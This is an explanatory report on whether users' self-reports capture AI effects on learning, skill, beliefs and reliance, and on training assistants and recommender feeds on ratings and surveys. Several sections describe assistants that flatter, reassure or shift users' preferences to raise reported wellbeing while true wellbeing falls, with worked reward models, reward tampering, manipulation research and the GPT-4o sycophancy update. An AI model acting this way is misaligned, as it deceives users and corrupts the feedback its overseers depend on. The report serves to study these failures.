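| Tutoring chatbot | 127% more | No better | Performed significantly better |

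Both groups were too optimistic. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not notice a loss in their learning, and students with the tutor perceived a gain that did not appear in their test results. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work, adds that even high-achieving students overestimated their learning.

A school that chose between the three methods by asking students would correctly conclude that the tutoring chatbot was better than the ordinary one. But it would also wrongly conclude that the tutoring chatbot was better than practising without AI, and that the ordinary chatbot did no harm.

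The students mostly lacked the information to judge their own learning. To know whether they had learned as much as their classmates, they would have needed to know how their classmates were doing and how they themselves would have done without the chatbot. They did have a page of solved problems, but they probably read too much into it, because the more the chatbot helped, the weaker the page was as evidence of what the student could do.

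Users who say AI helped them learn are sometimes right. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, in a supervised room. Students with access to AI scored higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. They also reported enjoying the learning more, so enjoyment and learning rose together. But the gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them, and students would find it hard to tell on the day whether their own gains would last.

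Gradual changes are even harder to notice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) reports that surveys of students show little change in how they study since generative AI arrived. The two researchers, who work at the education company McGraw Hill, examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics course. They compared word problems, which students can easily give to a chatbot, with problems answered by drawing on an interactive graph. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from the word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

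The records don't show which students used AI, and the surveys did not question the same students, so the contrast is only suggestive. Both could still be true, since 2.8% of a ten-minute problem is 17 seconds. A student would have to remember their own habits from almost three years earlier to notice the total, and many students in the later records were not yet at college then.

### Self-rated and tested AI skill

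There is little sign that users know how good they are at using AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) collected studies that both asked people to rate their AI skills and tested those skills. Three studies of German-speaking adults reported correlations between self-ratings and test scores of 0.21 (120 people), 0.04 (514 people) and 0.05 (2,131 people). The pooled correlation is 0.055, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16.

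A correlation of 0.055 is close to useless. If you pick two people at random, the one with the higher opinion of their AI skills would score higher on the test about 52% of the time, by the same calculation that gave 62% for reports of media use.

Noisy tests can't explain such a low correlation. The test in the largest study has a reliability of 0.71. If the self-ratings have a reliability of 0.9, correcting for random error in both raises the correlation only from 0.05 to about 0.06. The tests also correlate reasonably well with other tests of AI knowledge, at 0.58 and 0.59. They evidently measure something stable that differs from what the self-ratings measure, which is perhaps confidence.

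The evidence is narrow because all three studies come from one research programme and use the same family of self-rating questionnaires. The largest also reports a significance level that doesn't fit its correlation and sample size. A separate study of 288 teachers also found low correlations, from 0.07 to 0.24, between different parts of a self-rating and a test. A knowledge test may miss practical skill, since somebody could handle a chatbot well and be unable to explain how it works. But Verí describes another test, of knowledge about generative AI, whose scores predicted people's performance on tasks with an AI better than their self-rated proficiency did.

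The likely reason is a lack of feedback. People learn that they are bad at parallel parking because they hit the kerb, but a chatbot user who accepts a false answer often never finds out. Someone who has not caught a single error this year cannot tell from that alone whether the system was very accurate or they missed its errors.

### Warmth, flattery and personal advice

People find it harder to report an AI's influence on their beliefs than on their speed or learning, because a person who has been persuaded usually thinks the new belief is correct. To measure one such influence directly, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that displayed its own answer to each. For every participant, three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot with a warm or a neutral style, let them look up anything they liked,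 and used a browser extension to record the web pages they visited.

People agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Yazan and colleagues call this influence subconscious, which is plausible. Participants had little chance to detect it, because each of them met only one style of chatbot and could not tell how they would have answered a cooler one.

Users could check the chatbot's answers, but whether they did depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and hardly on the answers themselves. Some checked everything because they mistakenly believed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Others never checked, even though the information was a few clicks away, because they saw no reason to look.

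Flattery raises the same problem with more at stake. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) reviews recent experiments on sycophantic assistants, which flatter users as ChatGPT did after its April 2025 update. Cheng et al. found that several AI models gave more sycophantic advice than people did. In their follow-up experiments, published as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, sycophantic advice about conflicts with other people weakened users' intentions to act considerately. Ibrahim et al. followed people for longer and found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other humans feel more effortful and less satisfying.

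Suppose a man quarrels with his sister and tells a chatbot his side. The chatbot says he was right, and he decides not to apologise. If he later fills in a survey about whether the conversation helped, he may sincerely say yes. He doesn't know what a franker adviser would have told him or how the quarrel looked to his sister, and nothing in the flattering reply would prompt him to wonder.

Yet the researchers detected these effects with self-reports. The experiments worked because they put the same questions to people who had received different kinds of advice and compared the groups' answers, so no participant had to notice an effect. The man can answer "How willing are you to apologise?" but not "Did the chatbot make you less willing?" Much of the trouble with users' accounts of what AI does to them comes from asking the second kind of question, when putting the first kind to randomly assigned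 groups would be enough.

Users' answers to different questions about an AI's advice can diverge. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, participants talked with an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as their health, career or relationships. They later reported following its advice, but it did not improve their well-being (Luettgau et al., 2025). Following advice is a sign that people thought it worth following, but the trial suggests that a company would be wrong to take it as a sign that the advice did them good.

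Users can recognize and reject an AI's bad arguments. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment by Landes et al. (2026) that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. When the justification was bad, people seldom adopted the advice. They had the information they needed to judge the argument because they could read it on the screen. A well-made but one-sided argument gives users much less evidence that something is wrong.

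### Five days with a personalised chatbot

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effects of giving a chatbot information about its user. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing a set topic about their relationships, such as how they show affection. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. One kept summaries of the previous days' conversations, one had a profile of the person based on a long questionnaire, and one had no information about them.

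Participants noticed the personalisation but were less clearly aware of how it affected their own behaviour. Those with either personalised chatbot rated it as knowing and adapting to them much more than those with the unpersonalised one did, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. All three groups gave similar answers about how deep and intimate their conversations had been. But when the researchers counted the pieces of personal information in the transcripts, the number rose by about 0.25 per session with the chatbot that had a memory and about 0.16 with the unpersonalised one, a difference of roughly 0.4 disclosures per conversation by the fifth day.

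That is a small effect from an exploratory analysis, and the difference between the groups' overall averages (3.34 and 3.04 disclosures) was just short of statistical significance. The two measures also capture different things. A woman might mention her sister's name, her job and her commute without the conversation becoming any more intimate, in which case both her answer and the count would be right. Over time, participants' reports did match the transcripts. People in all three groups said their conversations grew deeper from day to day, and they did disclose more. They could notice a change in their own behaviour, but they couldn't tell how much of it was due to the chatbot's memory, because none of them had a version without it to compare.

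Participants' reported willingness to take advice also didn't match what they did. After the first session, people whose chatbot was designed to remember them said they were less likely to act on its advice than people with the unpersonalised one. After the last session, the researchers asked everyone to think of new uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI. The group whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of the impossible ones. Advice about a friendship is very different from ideas for using a household object, and the result could be due to chance, since the researchers ran many comparisons. But if it is real, people became more open to the chatbot's plausible suggestions than their earlier answers indicated.

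## Why training on a report can change the report and leave the behaviour

Researchers who survey people once have to work around the errors already in the answers. A company that trains an assistant on people's answers has a further problem, because the assistant talks to those people and can change the errors.

A user's report can be written as

R = W + B

where R is the report, W is the true state the company wants to improve, and B is the reporting error. All three use the survey's scale, and higher numbers are better. If a woman's real independence from her assistant is 5 and she reports 7, then B is 2. Forgotten phone checks, low mood and the order of the questions all belong in B. When the product changes, the change in R is the change in W plus the change in B, and the survey gives the company only the total. In a reporting shift, B changes without a matching change in W.

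### Choosing among versions with a noisy report

Suppose a company builds 20 versions of an assistant without looking at any survey, tries each on a different group of users, and releases the one whose users report the highest average wellbeing. That version probably scored well partly because it was better and partly because errors in the reports happened to raise its score.

If W and R are jointly normal across the versions, the expected true gain has a simple form:

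true gain (in standard deviations of W) = ρ × reported gain (in standard deviations of R)

Here ρ is the correlation between W and R. The best of 20 versions will typically score about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. If ρ is 0.5, its true state will be about 0.93 standard deviations above average. In survey points the shrinkage is greater. When W and B are unrelated, the real share of any reported gain is ρ², so a lead of eight points represents only two real ones. But as long as ρ is positive, the company can expect some improvement. (This ρ compares versions of an assistant, not people, so the 0.38 for media use can't be used here.)

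*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this shrinkage regressional Goodhart and argues that no imperfect measure can avoid it. It is also the mildest problem in this section. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because anyone who knows roughly how noisy the measure is can discount the gain.

The normal distribution matters, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum and assume that the error is unrelated to the true goal. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough, that correlation becomes negative, and choosing more strictly gives worse results. They suggest that in such cases, keeping fewer than about the top half can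 be counterproductive even when the overall correlation is 0.9. For example, one of the 20 versions might have a bug that shows the survey only to people who have just finished a task successfully, and that version could easily get the highest score even if it were the worst of the 20.

### When the assistant can move the error

Choosing among finished versions of the assistant doesn't change the error in each version's reports, but training can, because it changes the assistant's behaviour step by step towards whatever raises the reported wellbeing, R. An increase in the error, B, raises R as much as an equal increase in actual wellbeing, W.

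Suppose training can develop two kinds of behaviour. Each unit of x, which stands for honest help, raises W by 1. Each unit of y, which stands for reassurance, raises B by 3 and lowers W by 1. The report therefore rises by x + 3y − y, or x + 2y. Larger changes are harder to make, so let the cost be (x² + y²)/2. Training on the report then maximises

x + 2y − (x² + y²)/2

Increasing x raises the report at a rate of 1 and the cost at a rate of x, so x is worth increasing until it reaches 1. Increasing y raises the report at a rate of 2 and the cost at a rate of y, so the best amount is y = 2. Reports then rise by 1 + 4 = 5, while the true state changes by 1 − 2 = −1. If the company could train on W directly, and neither behaviour could go below zero, the best policy would be x = 1 and y = 0, and the true state would rise by 1.

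The result depends on what reassurance does:

| Effect of each unit of y | Best policy | Change in report | Change in true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| B up 3, W down 1 | x = 1, y = 2 | +5 | −1 |
| B up 3, W unchanged | x = 1, y = 3 | +10 | +1 |
| B up 1.5, W down 1 | x = 1, y = 0.5 | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| B up 1, W down 1 | x = 1, y = 0 | +1 | +1 |

If reassurance is harmless, users benefit, but by only a tenth of the reported gain. If reassurance lowers W as fast as it raises B, the report doesn't change, so training does not reinforce it.

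Training less hard reduces the damage in the first case but doesn't reverse it. If the company halves the weight on the report, the best policy is x = 0.5 and y = 1, and the true state still falls by 0.5. Economists have used the same model to study pay, with a worker in place of the assistant and a bonus in place of the reward signal. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a formula for the best weight to put on an imperfect performance measure. With these numbers that weight is −0.2, so a company in this position should not train on the report at all.

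Gibbons also points out that this cost formula leaves out the important case where two activities compete for effort. If the cost were (x + y)²/2, all the effort would go into y, which adds twice as much to the report as x does. The report would rise by 4 and the true state would fall by 2.

Data from before training might not reveal any of this. If the assistants used so far differ only in x, reports will correlate perfectly with true states, and the survey will look like an ideal measure. Gibbons, drawing on work by the economist George Baker, argues that a performance measure is good if it encourages valuable actions, not if it correlates highly with the goal. For example, a firm's earnings and share price may correlate because the business cycle affects both, yet managers paid on earnings have a reason to neglect the long term.

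### Two ways to lower reported reliance

An assistant can lower reported reliance by helping people rely on it less. It might ask a student to try the first paragraph alone, or explain a fix so that a programmer can make it without help next time. It can also make people feel less dependent while they use it just as much, by calling a jointly written draft "your essay" or praising the user's judgement. Someone who used to agree with the LLM-D12 item "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" might stop agreeing after either kind of conversation.

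Some changes could even improve the score by deepening the dependence. Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults included a statement about feeling uneasy, anxious or upset when they cannot use AI chatbots. If a company removes message limits and prevents outages, its users will seldom be without the chatbot and may have little unease to report, however much they have come to need it.

Users could answer sincerely throughout. As the previous section showed, people rarely know how they would manage without an assistant, so a small shift in how they see their use of it can change their answers without contradicting anything they have noticed.

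### Why a sound survey or correction can stop working

The difference in reported wellbeing between two groups in a trial is the difference in their actual wellbeing plus the difference in their reporting error. If nobody has tuned the assistant to the survey, the error may be about the same in both groups and cancel out. For example, everyone could overstate their independence by two points without affecting the comparison. A survey can therefore work well in a one-off randomised trial even if no individual answer is accurate.

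That assumption is no longer safe after training on the survey, because training favours whatever raises B. Another randomised trial doesn't solve the problem. In the worked example, a trial of the new assistant against the old one would show a five-point improvement in survey scores. The new assistant would have caused that improvement, even though the users' true state had fallen.

A correction can fail in the same way. Suppose the company tests what 1,000 users can do unaided, finds that they overstate their independence by two points on average, and subtracts two from every later report. Before training, the average report is 7, so the corrected figure is 5, which is right. After the training in the worked example, the average report is 12 and the corrected figure is 10, but users' true independence has fallen to 4.

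Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse a similar failure. In their model, a statistician fits a prediction formula to honest past data, then applies it to people who know the formula and can alter their own figures at a cost. People alter the figures that count most in the formula. When the cost of altering a figure grows with the square of the change, the predictions are too high by an amount proportional to the sum of the formula's squared coefficients. The correct response is to work out how much people will gain by altering their figures and adjust the formula in advance.

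That solution requires the statistician to know what each alteration costs. The company would need to know beforehand how every kind of reassurance affects users' answers and how readily training produces it, and a chatbot can reassure people in countless ways. Even a perfect correction might fix only the measurement. If the company subtracted 6 from every report, it would see that the true state had fallen by 1, but the incentive to reassure users would be just as strong. Likewise, people in Hennessy and Goodhart's model keep altering their figures even though the statistician already allows for it.

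A preference model has the same weakness, since developers fit it to ratings of earlier responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, a preference model may learn to reward length itself, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper measured how such problems grow with more training, but included the caveat that the results might not hold for models that can actively manipulate the measure. It described the models of the time as too weak to do this.

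### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the idea in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. Her familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers have only recently tried to express the law mathematically.

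Goodhart's law is too broad to show what will go wrong in a particular case, so Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into several mechanisms. The worked example is closest to the cobra effect, which they name after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it, a source the authorities had overlooked. Similarly, a reward for better survey answers can favour causes of better answers that the company never considered.

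Gibbons describes a case even closer to a chatbot survey. Sears, an American retailer, paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. A customer's approval was supposed to show that the repair was worth doing. But the mechanics also advised the customers, and misled some into approving unnecessary work. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

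### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when an AI system has an incentive to interfere with the process that produces its reward. It distinguishes the reward the system receives from the reward its designers intended. The system might alter the program that computes the reward, influence the human feedback that trains that program (feedback tampering), or distort the information the program receives (input tampering). For example, a self-driving car could tamper with its input by exploiting a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

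If the company uses users' answers to train a preference model, an assistant that shifts those answers is influencing the feedback. If the answers serve directly as the reward, the assistant is distorting the link between the user's state and the information about it. Everitt and colleagues mention a suggestion that social media algorithms already do something similar by influencing users' emotions to get more likes.

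This definition of reward tampering excludes cases where a system exploits a flaw in a fixed reward without changing the reward process. Developers often train chatbots against a fixed preference model with no users present, so the assistant cannot influence anyone during training. But if past users rated flattering responses more highly, the preference model will have learned to score flattery highly. An assistant that learns to flatter from this model is gaming the reward, not tampering with it, but it will still flatter the people who later use it.

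Everitt and colleagues describe tampering as an "instrumental goal", meaning that the system can cause the tampering and the tampering increases its reward. The system doesn't need a plan or any information about the survey. If 3% of an assistant's replies happen to include a reassuring remark, and those replies score slightly better, training will make such remarks more common.

The method is to draw the possible causes of the reward as a diagram with arrows. One route runs from the assistant's action to the user's true state and then to the report, and another runs from the action to the reporting error and then to the report. If the second route did not exist, the designers could rule out an incentive for the assistant to change the reporting error. Its presence shows only that such an incentive is possible, because an arrow may stand for an effect of zero. The equation R = W + B likewise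 does not show how much a real assistant changes B, the reporting error.

### Users whose standards change

The equation also assumes a fixed W to compare the report with. This assumption is reasonable for some kinds of reliance, such as whether a student can write an essay unaided. It is less clearly reasonable for wellbeing, because an assistant may change what a person wants or cares about.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health raised satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well did, so the assistant soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied. Her report of satisfaction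 is accurate, but when she first asked for help, she would have been horrified by this outcome.

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In their model, the score for each outcome depends on the person's current state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The AI's actions can change that state. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's way of judging develop differently than it would have without the AI.

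In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so a system that adds up Bob's scores over three or more steps does best by converting him.

A company could try to prevent this by rewarding only the immediate response. Carroll and colleagues show that this helps with slow kinds of influence but can encourage quick ones. Clickbait, for instance, gains attention now but loses trust later, so training rewards it only if the later loss isn't counted. Surveys should involve the same trade-off. Ratings given straight after a conversation favour whatever pleases people at the time. A survey a month later can record some of the harm, but it also gives the assistant time to change what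 users regard as normal.

Choosing one version of the person as the judge does not solve the problem either. If the person judges at the end, the system gains by making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human preferences resembles this, because people rate a response after it has affected them. If the person's original preferences are the standard, the system may hold them to views they would otherwise have outgrown. Each of the eight objectives the researchers compare either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing useful.

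Influence isn't always bad, since teachers and therapists are supposed to influence people. A response shift, meaning a change in how people judge their own wellbeing, isn't always an error either. A rise in reported wellbeing after such influence may therefore be real.

### When training favours the reporting error

The argument depends on three conditions. The first is that the assistant can change B. Zhao's survey experiments make this plausible for mood, since even the order of the questions changed students' depression scores. An answer the user can easily check, such as whether they own a car, is harder to change.

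Moving B must also take little effort compared with improving W. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can improve or cheat to get past a cutoff, where cheating takes less effort but may fail. When improving is easy, many people do it, although those already close to the cutoff still cheat. Everyone who acts cheats if improving is very hard. Moving the cutoff changes who improves and who cheats, but the overall pattern depends only on how much effort each option takes and how well it works. An assistant can reassure someone in one sentence, but teaching them to manage without reassurance may take months, and they may give the lessons a thumbs-down.

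Finally, the model has to produce the behaviour that moves B during training, because a response it never produces cannot earn a reward. This may not be much of a barrier, since chatbots already reassure and praise people, and training only has to make them do it more. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with simulated users in which sampling responses at random was enough for models to learn harmful ways of earning good feedback.

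### When honest help is the cheaper way

However, helping people may be the easiest way to get better reports from them. If someone wants a working spreadsheet, an assistant will probably get a better rating by producing one than by persuading them to like a broken one. In the last row of the table above, training on the report gives exactly the same result as training on the true state.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a scoring rule can encourage the right kind of effort. Its main example is a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. Students can raise both scores by studying, or they can cheat on the test or copy the homework. The teacher can encourage studying through grading unless students would get better scores by putting the same effort into cheating and copying.

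Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to both the test score and the homework score, an hour of cheating adds three points to the test score, and an hour of copying adds three to the homework score. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If both scores count equally, an hour of studying adds four points in total, while an hour of cheating or copying adds three, so the teacher can make studying the better choice without detecting any cheating.

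Honest help could have the same advantage if a company rewarded several outcomes and reassurance could improve only some of them. For example, the company could reward both a user's rating of an answer and whether the code in it runs, since reassurance can't make code run. Adding more survey questions would help much less, because one flattering conversation might put a user in a good mood and improve their answers about confidence, reliance and satisfaction all at once.

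A penalty can also make honest help the better choice. In the worked example, subtracting two points from the reward for each unit of y would remove the incentive for reassurance. But to apply the penalty, the company would have to recognise unwarranted reassurance, and some reassurance may be true, such as telling a capable student that she can manage alone.

The reply is therefore strongest where users soon find out whether the assistant really helped them. A traveller learns at the airport whether the assistant booked the flight. Someone who asks for help with difficult emails every week may never write one alone again, and so may never learn whether they still can.

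## Deployed products tuned to user ratings and surveys

Video platforms trained on users' answers years before chatbot companies did. YouTube added viewing time to its recommendations in 2012, because people often clicked on a video and left when it didn't match its title. According to Fortune (2019), the company changed the system again in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it judged partly from viewer surveys. YouTube explained in a 2021 article why viewing time was not enough. The writer, who had worked on the recommendations for over a decade, admitted to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language, and those evenings were a success when measured by viewing time.

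YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five as "valued watchtime".

### From a few answers to a score for every video

Very few viewers answer such questions. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users respond less than 2% of the time (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore produces an answer. To use the answers in ranking, a platform has to predict what the other viewers would have said.

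Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company uses survey answers to rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks users to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and those who don't, then converts each answer to a yes or a no. It then trains a small model to estimate the chance of a yes for any user and video. The model's inputs include features of the user and the video, and predictions that the main ranking system already makes. Videos with a high estimate get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with a low estimate move down.

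The survey answers help the system identify which behaviours are reliable signs of satisfaction. For example, watching to the end may be a good sign for a cooking lesson but a poor one for a video that holds back its ending.

Before this model, Meta used simple rules to guess which videos matched a person's interests. Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches the rules picked, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The model also found 66.1% of the videos that viewers considered a match, while the rules found 45.4%. About 39% of the videos were matches, as calculated from these figures and the overall accuracy of the rules (59.5%) and the model (71.5%). Labelling every video a mismatch would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were.

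Kuaishou builds survey answers into its ranking model. It pairs videos that got better answers with videos that got worse ones, and trains a separate part of the model to score the better-rated video in each pair higher. Those scores then adjust the main ranking. Without this separation, the huge volume of data on clicks and viewing time would outweigh the survey answers.

By 2024 this practice was common. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts or videos. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. That is too weak to predict the answer for one video well, but using the predictions can still improve a whole feed.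 If predictions and answers follow bell-shaped distributions, the tenth of videos with the highest predictions would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average.

YouTube keeps some answers out of training to check its predictions against them. This check measures how well the model predicts answers, but not whether the answers are a good guide to what people gained from a video.

The answers also depend on when and how the platform asks. Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it misses those who swipe away at once. Participants in the workshop had often found that asking whether a post made someone angry produced very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on five-point scales. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out with options from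 "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Some platforms tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. If so, the correlation is not independent evidence that either the answers or the measures are accurate.

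### What the experiments found

In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers makes people more likely to keep using a platform. Several companies have since published experiments. One comes from researchers at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), who asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Each experiment compared users whose feed took predicted answers into account with users whose feed did not:

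| Experiment | Survey answers | Use of the platform | Unwanted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 7 days, two settings | "Satisfied" up 0.9% and 0.5%; "dissatisfied" down 0.7% and 1.1% | Watch time up 0.6% and 0.5%; seven-day retention up 0.04% in both | No figure |
| Meta, over 10 million users | High ratings up 5.4%; low ratings down 6.8% | Total engagement up 5.2% | Rule violations down 0.3% |
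| Bakhshi and colleagues, 14 days | No figure | Sessions per user up 0.03%; like rate up 0.17% | Reported content down 1.4%; "not interested" responses down 2.6% |

Kuaishou and Meta trained on the same questions, so the better survey answers are the least surprising of these results. The fall in unwanted content is stronger evidence, because people who report a video or ask to see less of it are not answering the survey. *USM* (2024) describes a similar system, trained to predict complaints in surveys, whose launch reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. However, Bakhshi and colleagues' model also took signs of negative feedback as inputs. Some of the improvement may have come from better use of those signs, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the survey.

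The change that Bakhshi and colleagues tested increased retention slightly, adding about 300 sessions per million, with a margin of error almost as large.

They also compared three survey questions, putting each to a separate sample of roughly 59,000 to 76,000 people in 18 countries, and tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day. A model using only people's past behaviour and other background data was right 78% of the time. Adding people's answers about whether they were likely to return raised this to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video was worth their time, or whether it matched their interests, made no significant difference.

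This is impressive for a single question, given how much the platform already knew about its users. People who can't say how often they opened an app last week may still know whether they intend to open it tomorrow. But someone who wants to stop and can't might also answer "very likely". A company that chose its survey question by how well it predicts return would drop "Was this video worth your time?", even though it comes closest of the three to asking what the viewer gained.

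### Where surveys improved on clicks

Surveys are most useful when people click on things they would rather not see. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they later say they dislike those posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people would call them worth their time. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

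Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared clicks with stated wishes on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users, who rated the tweets in random order, wanted the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), and wanted its political choices less (by 0.18). The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed much more anger. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

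Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted. It contained less anger and fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, but about as many attacks on the other side as before. People can sincerely prefer a feed that gives them a one-sided view. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm, so a real feed might behave differently.

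YouTube acknowledges this limit, noting that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which it does not want to recommend. Human evaluators judge whether videos about news and similar topics are accurate and come from a reliable source, and YouTube trains a model on their judgements. The results can override both clicks and survey responses.

### Satisfaction with a video and satisfaction with life

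YouTube now says one of its algorithm's two goals is to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction. But a star rating covers only one video, so a person could give five stars to each of 40 videos and still regret spending the evening watching them.

Platforms have also asked users broader questions, such as about their wellbeing, but product changes hardly affect the answers. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interaction. It surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom had gone without the changes for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not affect wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

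Feeds may still be harmful despite these results, because experiments of this kind change the feed for only some users and so miss effects that reach everybody, such as a change in what people post. The results suggest that a company would struggle to train a feed on reported wellbeing, because almost nothing it did would visibly change users' answers.

Early results from short tests can also reverse over time. When YouTube began to demote tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months. Facebook removed several quality checks from some users' feeds, including one against clickbait. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. The Kuaishou test lasted seven days, and the test by Bakhshi and colleagues lasted 14. The small retention gains in both tests could grow, vanish or reverse over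 a longer period, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish long-run value for users.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

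OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal from thumbs ratings, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem.

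For example, suppose a frank reply scores 6 on the primary signal and 4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 7. Training on the primary signal alone favours the frank reply. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight, the frank reply still wins, by 5.4 to 4.9. Now suppose another change makes the primary signal more lenient, so that the flattering reply scores 5 on it. Without the thumbs signal, the frank reply wins by 6 to 5. With both changes, the flattering reply wins by 5.6 to 5.4.

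The numbers in the example are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own. In the example, removing either change would have prevented the flattery, so testing each change separately could miss the problem. For the same reason, it may make little sense to ask what share of the blame belongs to the ratings.

OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. The incident is therefore good evidence that thumbs ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, though it gives little indication of how much. Experiments that train models on simulated ratings can isolate the effect of ratings.

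Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of responses, and how they used it.

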